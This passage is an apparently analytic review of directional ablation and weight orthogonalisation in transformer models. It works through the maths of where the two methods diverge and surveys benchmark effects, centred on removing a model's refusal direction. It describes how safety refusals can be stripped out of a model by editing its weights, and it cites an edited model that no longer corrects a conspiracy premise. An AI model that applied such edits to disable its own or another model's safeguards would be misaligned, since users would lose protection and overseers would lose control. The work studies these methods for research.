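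Taken literally, directional ablation leaves in place whatever the last MLP writes along r, while weight orthogonalisation removes it. No later block uses this component, but it can change the scores for the next token. Adding a projection after the last MLP and before the final normalisation makes the two methods agree. The proof in Arditi and colleagues' appendix covers every matrix that writes to the stream, so it assumes this extra projection. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* avoids the problem by defining the projection for every contribution to the stream, including the last MLP's.

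The detail matters because researchers use results from one method as evidence about the other. Arditi and colleagues state that their measurements of directional ablation also hold exactly for the weight edit, and Yamaguchi and colleagues use the two methods interchangeably. Both are justified if the projection covers the last write and the other premises hold.

### Folding a constant offset into a bias

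Activation addition adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, and researchers disagree about whether a change to the weights can do the same. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". But Arditi and colleagues subtract a vector at the start of a layer by subtracting it from the bias of the previous layer's MLP.

The disagreement comes down to whether "weights" includes biases. A matrix alone can't produce a constant offset, because it gives zero when its input is zero. A bias is a constant offset. Zhu and Khalili state the general rule that an edit folds into a linear layer exactly when it is affine, that is, when it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. If the layer computes Wt + b, the edited output is

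M(Wt + b) + c = (MW)t + (Mb + c)

so MW is the new matrix and Mb + c is the new bias. Directional ablation has M = P and c = 0. Activation addition leaves the matrix alone and adds v to the bias. Arditi and colleagues are therefore right for any model that has, or can accept, a bias at that point.

Many current models, including all those in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, have no bias at the output of their MLPs. Folding in an offset there would require a new parameter, which the software that runs the model would have to support. Glass and colleagues' statement is accurate if the only options are the matrices they list and the offset has to enter after an MLP.

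A value bias, where a model has one, is only a partial substitute. Changing it adds the same vector to the stream at every token, but before the same layer's MLP, whose output then changes by an amount that depends on the input. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* proves that no change to a layer's attention parameters reproduces a constant shift at the layer's output.

At the start of the first layer, an offset needs no bias at all, because adding v to every row of the embedding table has the same effect. (The table stores one row per token, and the model looks up exactly one of them for each token in the text.)

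This also makes it possible to build affine ablation into the weights. Suppose we want to hold the component along r at 2.8 throughout the model instead of at zero. If we orthogonalise every writer and then add 2.8r to every token embedding, the stream starts with a component of 2.8, and no later write changes it. If we instead added 2.8r to the bias of every orthogonalised writer, the offsets would accumulate, and the component would be 28 after ten writes.

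## When the two methods give different results

Real models and edits can break each of the proof's six premises. Some failures are harmless, but others make the two methods produce very different streams. Each example below drops one premise and holds every block's write fixed, although in a real model, changing the stream would also change what later blocks write. Results without a citation are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published measurements.

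### Partial strength

Take a stream that starts with no component along r, and four blocks that would each write 1 along it. At strength a, the weight edit multiplies each write by 1 − a once. Directional ablation multiplies the whole running sum by 1 − a after every write, so by the end it has shrunk the first write four times and the last write once. With a = 0.5, the component grows as follows:

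| After write | Edited weights | Stream projected after each write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9375 |

If g = 1 − a is the fraction kept, the weight edit ends at 4g and the repeated projection at g + g² + g³ + g⁴. These are equal only at g = 0 (full removal) and g = 1 (no intervention).

Amplification uses the same formulas with g above 1. With g = 2, the weight edit doubles each of the four writes from 1 to 2, so the component ends at 8. Doubling the stream's component after every write gives 2, 6, 14 and finally 30.

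The difference between the methods grows with depth. A 32-layer model adds 65 vectors to the stream, counting the embedding. If each contributed 1 along r, a strength of 0.1 would reduce the original total of 65 to 58.5 with edited weights, but to 9.0 with repeated projection. A nominal 10% removal, repeated after every write, therefore removes 86% of the component. Doubling the component instead would give 130 with edited weights and about 7 × 10¹⁹ with the repeated operation. A strength that works well for one method therefore doesn't indicate the right strength for the other.

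Glass and colleagues state that their amplification edit matches the operation h + a·r(r·h) at inference time. The match is exact at any strength if h is the output of a single writer, as in their derivation of the weight edit, where h = Wt. If h is the whole stream, as in their definition of projection at inference time, only full removal matches. To reproduce a partial weight edit while the model runs, the code has to scale the component along r in each embedding and each block's output before adding it to the stream. In the example, each block then adds 0.5 and the total is 2.0, as with edited weights.

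The weight edit cannot in general reproduce repeated partial projection, whatever strengths are chosen. Suppose only the first of the four blocks writes along r. Repeated projection at half strength leaves 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 of the original component after successive blocks. With edited weights, the later blocks still write nothing along r, so the component stays at its value after the first block.

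Layer-specific strengths can still be useful for other reasons. Glass and colleagues chose them for the brevity direction because uniform doubling produced degenerate text in preliminary tests, even though they applied it to the weights, where doubling has a milder effect.

### A different direction in each layer

Difference in means gives each layer its own direction, so one can remove a different direction at each layer. Directional ablation then removes the current layer's direction from the whole residual stream. Weight orthogonalisation stops the layer's blocks from writing along that direction, but it leaves whatever earlier layers wrote along it.

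For example, a model might have two layers that each write once. The first removes the direction (1, 0) and would otherwise write (3, 5). The second removes (0.6, 0.8) and would otherwise write (1, 2).

| Stage | Directional ablation | Weight edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After layer 1 | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Layer 2's write | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Sum | (1, 7) | (−0.32, 5.24) |
| After projection | (−2.72, 2.04) | no projection |
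| Component along (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 4 |

The weight edit leaves a component of 4 along the second direction, all of it from the first layer's write. Both results also have a component along the first direction. It is larger in magnitude after directional ablation (−2.72) than after the weight edit (−0.32), because subtracting a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) also changes the first entry.

Removing all the layers' directions everywhere, using a shared orthonormal basis, makes the two methods agree again. With 32 directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, this deletes at most 0.8% of the dimensions. The methods also agree with fewer removals, if each layer removes its own direction and those of all later layers, and the embedding removes every direction. The stream that reaches a layer then already lacks every direction that layer removes, which is enough for the induction. But later layers can write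 the first layer's direction back into the stream, since they don't remove it.

### Partial coverage

In the running example, the embedding adds 1 along r, attention in layer 3 adds 6 and the MLP in layer 12 adds −2. Projecting r out of the stream just after that MLP sets the component to 0. Orthogonalising only that MLP's output matrix stops it from writing along r, but this raises the component from 5 to 7 because the MLP was cancelling part of what attention had written.

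*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* proves that this difference holds more generally. The paper writes a layer as x + WF(x), where F(x) is the vector of hidden values inside the MLP. Changing W affects only the WF(x) term, while multiplying the sum by a matrix changes both terms in the same way. Neither kind of change can produce every combination of the two terms, so the paper's method trains both kinds together.

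Editing only one component that writes to the stream can miss a large part of the stream. In a small Llama model on Winogrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* found that each MLP's output was between 40% and 70% of the size of the stream leaving its layer, depending on the layer.

A weight edit can also miss a matrix by accident, when the architecture has one that writes to the residual stream but isn't on the usual list. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small models, E2B and E4B, with extra embeddings for each layer. In E2B these hold 2.34 billion parameters, nearly half of the model. A full weight edit would also have to include any matrix that adds them to the stream. An edit that covered only the token embedding, attention outputs and MLP outputs would leave that matrix's contribution along r in place. Directional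 ablation would remove the contribution at the next projection, whatever its source.

The two methods can also differ in which token positions they affect. Directional ablation can remove the direction from the residual stream at selected tokens only, such as the last token of a prompt. Weight orthogonalisation edits the attention and MLP output matrices, which the model uses at every position, so the edit applies to all tokens.

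### Normalised block outputs

Normalising a block's output can undo part of a weight edit, because the normalisation comes after the edited matrix. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) state that both models normalise outputs as well as inputs, and Gemma 4 does too. OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Its developers made this change and added a normalisation inside attention to stabilise training, but only the output normalisation matters for removing directions.

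RMSNorm multiplies each entry by a learned scale called a gain. (Gemma 2 stores the gain minus one, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) explains, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Uneven gains can put a component along r back into a block's output, just as they can into its input. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and the gains are (2, 1), an edited output of (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r. The gains turn it into (1.6, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. RMSNorm also divides by the root mean square, 0.71 here, which raises the component to 0.68.

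The problem arises only when the gains differ between entries. Multiplying the whole vector by a single scale leaves a zero component at zero. Gemma 4 has a scale of this kind at each block, which keeps the activations within the range of a 16-bit format.

The obvious repair is to adjust the direction that the weight edit removes. The written vector has no component along r if the output before normalisation is perpendicular to r multiplied entry by entry by the gains, here (1.2, 0.8). Orthogonalising the writer against that vector, scaled to length one, does remove the component. But it doesn't reproduce directional ablation, as an original output of (1, 1) shows:

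| Intervention | Before normalisation | Written to the stream | Component along r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Directional ablation after normalisation | (1, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Weight edit along r | (0.16, −0.12) | (2.26, −0.85) | 0.68 |
| Weight edit along (1.2, 0.8) | (−0.15, 0.23) | (−1.57, 1.18) | 0 |

The adjusted edit writes a vector that is about twice as long as the correct one and points the opposite way. Part of the error comes from the gains, because the edit subtracts a multiple of (1.2, 0.8), which the gains turn into a multiple of (2.4, 0.8), whereas directional ablation subtracts a multiple of r.

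A second adjustment fixes this part. It subtracts a multiple of u, which is r divided entry by entry by the gains, here (0.3, 0.8). The gains then turn the subtracted vector back into a multiple of r. If v is r multiplied entry by entry by the gains, the edited matrix is W − u(vᵀW), so the change to W is still rank-one. The output before normalisation becomes (0.4, −0.6), and the gains alone would turn this into (0.8, −0.6), which is what directional ablation leaves.

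But RMSNorm also divides by the root mean square, which is 1 for the original output and 0.51 for the edited one, so the model writes (1.57, −1.18). The direction is now right, but the vector is still about twice as long as it should be.

No edit to the writer can remove this last error. As *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out, every output of RMSNorm lies on one ellipsoid, whose shape depends on the gains. Dividing any of these outputs by the gains gives a vector with a root mean square of 1. Directional ablation acts after the normalisation, so its result can lie off the ellipsoid. Here, dividing its result of (0.8, −0.6) by the gains gives (0.4, −0.6), which has a root mean square of 0.51, so RMSNorm could not have produced (0.8, −0.6) from any input.

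Changing the gains as well wouldn't help in general. Outputs with different amounts of r end up at different distances from the ellipsoid, so no fixed set of gains works for all of them. An exact match would need another matrix after the normalisation, which these architectures don't have.

The size of the error depends on how much of a block's output lies along r. With equal gains, if r accounts for a tenth of the output's length, the weight edit makes the rest only 0.5% too large. The error is much larger when the block writes almost entirely along r. Suppose its output is 10 along r and 0.1 along a perpendicular direction. Directional ablation leaves the small part at its normal size. The weight edit removes the r component before the normalisation, which then makes the small part a hundred times larger, and the block adds this amplified remainder to the stream.

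The two-dimensional example also exaggerates the leak from uneven gains. Suppose a stream has 4,096 entries, and the gains vary by about 50% around their average and have no relation to r. The terms that make up the leak then have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a component along r of about 0.5/√4096, or 0.8% of the length of the written vector. A direction concentrated in a few entries with unusual gains could leak far more. Measuring r·x in the edited model would show how large the leak is for a particular model and direction.

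Ignoring these normalisations can cause large errors in a related calculation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits what attention writes in OLMo 3 into the contributions of its heads. When the calculation left out the output normalisation, the contributions summed to 3.05 times what the model actually wrote. Including the normalisation's gain and division brought the ratio to 0.9999. In Llama 3.1, which normalises only the inputs of its blocks, the ratio was 1.0008 with no correction.

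That correction is exact when applied to one token at a time, because the token's root mean square is then known. A weight edit can't use this value, because the same matrix applies to every token and the root mean square differs between tokens.

The original Gemma models, which are among the 13 models Arditi and colleagues tested, normalise only the block inputs, according to *Gemma* (2024). The output-normalisation problem therefore doesn't affect their Gemma results, but it would affect the same experiment on any later Gemma generation.

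### Shared input and output embeddings

The two Gemma models that Arditi and colleagues tested use one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, as do all sizes of Gemma 2. Weight orthogonalisation edits this matrix, so it also changes how these models score the next token.

Let h be the final stream after the last normalisation, and e the row of the matrix that belongs to some token. The token's score is e·h. If the edit replaces e with Pe, the score becomes (Pe)·h, and because P is symmetric,

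(Pe)·h = e·(Ph)

The edited model therefore behaves as if it used the original unembedding, with one extra projection between the final normalisation and the unembedding. If h has no component along r, this projection changes nothing and the two methods still agree, even though the same edited matrix is used for both embedding and unembedding.

The final stream has no component along r before that normalisation, but uneven gains can create one, just as they can after a block. In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), gains of (2, 1, 1) turned (−0.32, 0.24, 3) into h = (−0.64, 0.24, 3), with a component of −0.19 along r. For a token with e = (1, 2, 3), ignoring the division by the root mean square, directional ablation gives a score of

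e·h = −0.64 + 0.48 + 9 = 8.84

while the edited model gives 9.26. The difference is the token's own component along r, 2.2, multiplied by the 0.19 that the extra projection removes. Tokens whose rows have no component along r keep the same score, so the shared matrix can change the ranking of the candidates.

Making the two methods agree requires one of two changes. The first is to store a separate, unedited copy of the embedding matrix for the unembedding. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the embedding has 590 million of about 2.6 billion parameters, so the copy adds 23% to the parameter count. In the largest, it adds about 4%. The second is to add a projection to directional ablation after the last normalisation. This adds very little computation, but it gives directional ablation the same side effect as the weight edit.

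Leaving the shared matrix unedited is no solution, since each token's original component along r would then stay in the stream.

Arditi and colleagues claim that results for one method hold exactly for the other. Strictly speaking, the two Gemma models are an exception, unless the paper's code stored separate copies. The size of the discrepancy depends on how uneven the final gains are along r.

### Several parallel residual streams

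Some newer architectures replace the single residual stream with several. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) introduced the design: the model starts with n copies of each token's embedding, mixes the copies at every block, and adds them together at the end. If the n streams are the rows of a matrix X, one block computes

X′ = AX + b·F(cX)

Here c is a row of n weights that combines the streams into the block's input, F is the block, b is a column of n weights that distributes the block's output among the streams, and A is an n-by-n matrix of mixing weights. *mHC-SSM* (2026) gives the update in an equivalent form.

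This looks like a threat to the proof, which relies on simple addition, but with full coverage the two methods still agree. Every entry of A multiplies a whole stream by one number. If each stream has no component along r, then neither does any weighted sum of them. The block's output has no component along r either, whatever share of it each stream receives. As a calculation, projecting all the streams means multiplying X by P on the right, and

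(AX + b·F)P = A(XP) + b·(FP) = AX + b·(FP)

which is the induction step from before, with the mixing matrix carried along. The last equality holds because XP = X for streams that already lack the component.

In many versions the mixing weights are not constants. *GHC* (2026) describes how the dynamic form of hyper-connections predicts them from the normalised streams, so they vary from token to token. The argument still holds, because both methods have the same streams at every step and therefore compute the same weights.

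However, directional ablation must be applied to every stream. Suppose two streams each have a component of 4 along r, and the code removes r from only the first, leaving components of 0 and 4. If the next block averages the two streams, both end up with a component of 2.

Mixing can also magnify anything that an incomplete edit leaves behind. If the weights in each row of A add up to 1.1, a component of 0.01 in every stream grows to about 3 after 60 blocks, because 1.1⁶⁰ is roughly 300. *mHC* (2025) requires the weights in A to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one, so a component of 0.01 in every stream stays at 0.01.

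*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that, under this constraint, the average of the streams behaves exactly like an ordinary residual stream. The partial-strength results therefore apply to that average too. If the blocks add 1 to it on each of four writes, half strength again leaves 2.0 with edited weights and 0.94 with repeated projection.

The proof fails for one variant, the generalised hyper-connections in *Virtual Width Networks* (2025). Their pseudocode divides the hidden vector into m segments and mixes the segments instead of full-width copies. If the direction r spans several segments, mixing them can give a vector a component along r that it didn't have before. For example, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and segments one entry wide, the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r, but swapping its segments gives (−0.6, 0.8), which has a component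 of 0.28.

Directional ablation would remove this component at its next projection, while orthogonalising the weights that write to the stream would not. Removal would remain complete after any mixing if every segment of the stream were perpendicular to every segment of r, but this could remove m² dimensions instead of one.

### Rounding

Released models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Rounding a number to bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.4%, and typically by about 0.17%.

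Rounding leaves a small component along the removed direction in each column of an orthogonalised matrix. If a column has 4,096 entries of typical size s, its component along an unrelated direction is a sum of 4,096 terms of about s/64 each, with random signs, so it is typically about s. The edit sets this component to zero, but rounding the edited entries adds an error of 0.17% to each term. These errors also have random signs, so they add up to about 0.0017s, roughly one six-hundredth of the component the column would have had by chance.

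Rounding in the stream can matter more. If the software also keeps the stream in bfloat16, each addition rounds the whole sum, including everything earlier blocks wrote. For a stream vector of length 100, one addition introduces an error of about 0.003 along r. In an orthogonalised model these errors build up to about 0.02 after 64 additions, while directional ablation removes the earlier ones at every projection. Both errors are small compared with the component of 5 in the running example.

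Quantised models store weights more coarsely. Google DeepMind releases Gemma 4 in bfloat16 and in compressed versions, one of which gives each small block of weights a shared scale and about four bits per weight. If each block holds 32 weights with a bell-shaped distribution, and the steps are an eighth of the block's largest weight, the typical error is about 0.085s. Quantising an orthogonalised matrix this way would bring back a component along the removed direction of about 8% to 9% of its chance-level size, fifty times as much as bfloat16 does.

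The order of editing and quantising matters even more. The edit changes a typical entry by only about s/64, or 0.016s, whereas half a quantisation step is about 0.15s. Editing a four-bit matrix and rounding the result to the same steps therefore returns nearly every entry to its old value, and the edit is lost. Editing the 16-bit matrix before quantising it avoids this. Its entries lie at all positions between the steps, so the edit makes about one in twenty round to a neighbouring step, which is enough to preserve the edit on average.

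These figures are based on the assumption that rounding errors are unrelated to r. Glass and colleagues suggest that quantisation might damage a weight edit at least as much as further training does, but they did not test this.

Small numerical differences can still lead to different texts. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, an error in the third decimal place can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. Two runs may therefore produce different answers even if their next-token probabilities are almost identical given the same preceding text, so comparing those probabilities on a fixed text is a better test of agreement.

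## Effects on capability

Both methods change the input to every later block, so either could damage abilities unrelated to the removed concept. The main evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who orthogonalised each of their 13 chat models against its own refusal direction and ran the original and edited versions on six benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and TinyHellaSwag. TinyHellaSwag is a 400-question sample of a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

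### Thirteen models before and after the edit

Arditi and colleagues tested the models with the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Those settings leave out the chat template, the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. Some chat models behave poorly without these markers, but the aim was to compare two versions of a model, not to find its best possible score. The results therefore come from a format that differs from ordinary chat use.

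The changes below are in percentage points, and the averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores:

| Benchmark | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise | Models that fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) | +0.2 (Qwen 14B) | 9 of 13 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) | +0.7 (Yi 34B) | 9 of 13 |
| Winogrande | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) | +0.7 (Yi 6B) | 8 of 13 |
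| TinyHellaSwag | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama-3 8B) | +3.2 (Qwen 7B) | 7 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) | +1.5 (Llama-2 70B) | 10 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) | none | 13 of 13 |

Outside TruthfulQA, the average change is under one point on every benchmark, and Arditi and colleagues could not distinguish most of the individual changes from noise. However, across these benchmarks, scores fell in 43 of 65 comparisons, rose in 20 and stayed the same in 2. If the edit had no effect, falls and rises should be about equally common. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the same models recur in each row, but the edit seems more likely to lower scores by a fraction of a point than to have no effect.

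Qwen 7B is the clear exception. Its GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8, and its MMLU score from 56.8 to 54.8. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 6.3-point drop is too large to be explained by sampling error. Arditi and colleagues also single out Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on Winogrande. They don't explain why these two models lost more accuracy than the rest. Neither model family nor size explains it, since Qwen 1.8B and Qwen 14B lost at most one point on GSM8K and Qwen 72B gained slightly.

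GSM8K may be more sensitive to the edit than MMLU because one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong. Qwen 7B kept 96.5% of its MMLU score. If it also kept 96.5% of its accuracy on each step of a word problem, it would keep about 87% of its accuracy on four-step problems, which matches the share of its GSM8K score that it kept. The match could be a coincidence. Yi 34B's MMLU score also fell, but its GSM8K score rose by 0.5 points.

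### The fall on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects the removed behaviour rather than a loss of knowledge. The benchmark includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. A model without a refusal direction might well answer them differently.

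General damage seems a poor explanation for the drop in TruthfulQA, because it would lower the other scores too. Gemma 2B lost 5.4 points on TruthfulQA and no more than 1.0 on any other benchmark. Arditi and colleagues also cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who saw TruthfulQA fall after removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning. Two quite different procedures have the same side effect, so the cause is probably the lost behaviour and not the projection itself.

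There is much less direct evidence. Arditi and colleagues show one example, a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. The edited model replied that there was no definitive proof either way and listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. Neither model refused, but the edited one did not correct the user, so the removed direction may affect more than refusal.

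Under the leaderboard's settings, TruthfulQA compares the probability the model assigns to a list of true answers with the probability it assigns to a list of false ones, rather than grading free text. A lower score means the model assigns relatively more probability to the false answers, which is a broader change than answering questions it used to decline.

Within each of the five model families, the score falls less as the models get larger. From smallest to largest, the four Qwen models lose 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points, and the three Llama-2 models lose 3.7, 1.4 and 1.0. If size had no influence, the chance of all five families showing this order would be about 1 in 1,150. Sensitive subject matter can't fully explain the falls, since every model answered the same questions. Perhaps larger models have more ways of telling a true statement from a false one and depend less on any single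 direction.

Scores for each category of question would largely settle whether Arditi and colleagues are right. If they are, scores should fall steeply on questions about conspiracies and stereotypes and hardly at all on subjects such as nutrition. Until someone publishes those scores, the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

### From edited weights to directional ablation

All of these benchmark scores come from models with edited weights, so applying them to directional ablation relies on the proof that the two methods agree. Arditi and colleagues' experiment meets the proof's main premises, since it removes one direction at full strength from every component that writes to the residual stream. The remaining gaps are the last MLP's output, the shared embedding matrix in the Gemma models, and rounding. These are probably too small to change a benchmark average by much, though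 this estimate isn't based on a measurement.

A direct check would be to run the same benchmarks on one model three times: unedited, with directional ablation, and with orthogonalised weights. No published comparison of this kind seems to exist.

Such a comparison should run all three versions on the same software at the same precision. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, study what happens when a user objects to a correct answer. They ran the same weights on two programs, one that can intercept activations and one that can't. The model's most likely continuation differed between the programs often enough to distort a small effect. Switching from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 also changed the label on 11.6% of the conversations they graded. If a researcher ran directional ablation on the first program and the orthogonalised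 model on the second, the result would mix differences between the methods with differences between the programs.

### Why removing one direction can cost so little

Removing one direction from the residual stream of Llama-3 8B deletes one of 4,096 dimensions, or 0.02% of the space. This small fraction doesn't explain the small loss of capability, because activations aren't spread evenly over the dimensions. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that activations after the last layer cluster around a single shared direction. If an activation has a cosine of 0.9 with such a direction, projecting out that one dimension removes 81% of the vector's squared length and leaves a vector less than half as long.

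A better guide is the change in what other computations read. Suppose a later block reads the component along another direction f, also of length one. After the removal of r, it reads

f·x′ = f·x − (f·r)(r·x)

The error is the overlap between the two directions, f·r, multiplied by the activation's component along r, r·x. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have an overlap of about 1/64. With a component of 5 along r, as in the running example, the error is then about 0.08. If the overlap is 0.5, the average that *Gathered, Not Admitted* found between language directions, the error is 2.5. Removing r therefore has little effect on unrelated tasks when the directions the model reads for them are nearly perpendicular to r, or when r·x is small during those tasks.

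Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, treat an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions and change one feature by an amount δ. They prove an upper limit on the average gap between the intended and the actual output. One part of this limit is present even without an intervention, and the other grows with δ² and with the squared overlaps between features. The theorem explains why the same operation can be harmless for one direction and damaging for another. However, an upper limit doesn't show how much damage occurs, and their experiments swap one feature for another (such as one first name for a different one) instead of deleting a direction.

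The component along r can also be substantial on ordinary text. In Llama-3.2-3B, Dang and Ngo measured an average cosine of −0.28 between the refusal direction and last-layer activations on everyday instructions, so the direction accounted for about 8% of the activations' squared length. That is about 240 times the share of a random direction in the model's 3,072 dimensions. They removed directions only after the last layer, and the side effects on everyday answers were greater in models where the refusal direction overlapped more with the shared direction. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points, even where the model's free text collapsed into repetition, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit has done no harm.

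Random directions provide a useful baseline. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions for six newer models. The table gives each model's original score and the change, in percentage points, after removing either the refusal direction or a random direction:

| Model | Original score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
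| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Removing a random direction changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Removing the refusal direction did about the same in five of the models and cost Qwen3-32B 2.1 points. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even that loss could be noise. (The paper describes it as 2.1% of the original score, but a fall of 2.1 points from 74.7 is 2.8%.)

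The paper calls its intervention both ablation and orthogonalisation. The difference could matter for the two Gemma 3 models, which normalise their blocks' outputs, but removing the refusal direction changed their scores by at most 0.2 points.

These results extend the earlier finding to newer models, but only on a narrow test. The models had only four tokens to answer, and the score depended on the first letter from A to D. That left the Qwen3 models no room for the long reasoning they can do before answering. A small error that doesn't change a one-letter answer might still make a long calculation go wrong. Even removing a random direction can visibly affect longer text. It changed the wording of most responses in *From Behavior to Mechanism*.

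### Directions selected for low damage

Arditi and colleagues selected the 13 directions in the original experiment partly because removing them had little effect on harmless prompts. From candidates at different layers and token positions, they discarded any whose removal changed the model's predictions on 32 held-out harmless instructions by an average KL divergence of 0.1 or more. A shift from 80/20 to 60/40 between two tokens is roughly that large. The directions they kept scored between 0.014 and 0.092. The benchmark results therefore do not show how removing the discarded candidates would affect capability.

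The filter probably doesn't explain the whole result, because it is quite loose. It measured predictions only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer, so a direction that the model needs halfway through a calculation could pass. Among the directions that passed, KL divergence also predicted damage poorly. Llama-2 13B had the highest value, 0.092, but lost nothing on MMLU and 0.3 points on GSM8K. Qwen 7B had a lower value, 0.069, but lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

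Other procedures can reduce capability much more. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared weight-edit implementations across models and reported changes on GSM8K ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. The small average loss in the original experiment therefore reflects how that experiment chose and removed a direction, and doesn't hold for rank-one edits in general.

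### Sycophancy and personalisation

Refusal is unusual in that a model hardly needs it to solve a maths problem or pass a school exam. Directions for other behaviours are a better test of whether removing a direction generally does little harm to capability, but few experiments have tested this by removing one at every layer and running a general benchmark.

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that separates cases where a model gives in to a user's objection from cases where it keeps its correct answer, and projected it out at every layer, including after the last MLP. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), or roughly a quarter. The same procedure had no detectable effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction separated the two kinds of case less well, so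 removing just any direction is not enough to make a model keep its correct answers.

The experiment provides little information about capability, however. The removal was already active when the model first answered each trivia question, and it changed some of those answers. Aamir and Bin Adil kept only the questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the removal. This filter makes sense for studying capitulation, but it excluded any question the model could no longer answer. The number of those questions would have been a simple measure of the damage.

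Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured general accuracy in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, but they removed directions at no more than four layers. These directions represent hints about a user's race, gender or age, which can change the films a model recommends. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, full removal changed accuracy on 500 MMLU questions by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three questions.

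Raising the strength to 5 turns the component into minus four times its original value, a much larger change than plain removal makes. Even then, the largest loss on these questions was 2.8 points. But the effect on behaviour also grew with strength. In Qwen3-8B, the share of race-associated recommendations kept falling as the strength rose to 5, so full removal caused little loss partly because it changed behaviour less.

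### Language and mathematics

Removing a direction can also raise a score. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about a prompt's language interferes with reasoning. They averaged a model's activations for each of 11 languages and found the directions along which the averages differ. They reduced the activations' components along those directions in the middle layers and restored those components in higher layers. Their main test was MGSM, which has 250 grade-school maths problems in each language.

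The average score rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Several were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One of these, QwQ-32B, improved from 83.3 to 84.6. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and reasoning are largely separable inside a model. They restored the language components in the upper layers because removing them there made the models answer in the wrong language. Stronger removal pushed the answers increasingly towards English. Removing these directions from the whole model would therefore impair its ability to answer in the right language, which a maths score alone doesn't measure.

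Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured that cost in Qwen2.5-7B. They tried 37 variants of the intervention and counted an answer as a success only if it was both correct and in the language of the question. The table gives the unedited model, the variant with the highest accuracy and the variant with the most successes, all in percent:

| Intervention | Correct | Right language | Both |
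| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, full strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

Projecting out ten directions at half strength raised accuracy by 3 points, but almost a fifth of the answers were now in the wrong language, and the share of fully successful answers fell by 8.8 points. Punglia and colleagues found a similar trade-off without intervening on the activations. They kept each problem in its original language but translated the prompt's worked examples and answer cue into Chinese. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average across nine languages, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. Some of the apparent gain from removing language directions may therefore come from the model switching to a language in which it does maths better.

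The losses Punglia and colleagues found don't overturn the earlier result. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength for each language, and in their models the share of answers in the right language stayed about the same or rose. Punglia and colleagues used fixed settings, and they state that their losses don't change how the published gains should be interpreted.

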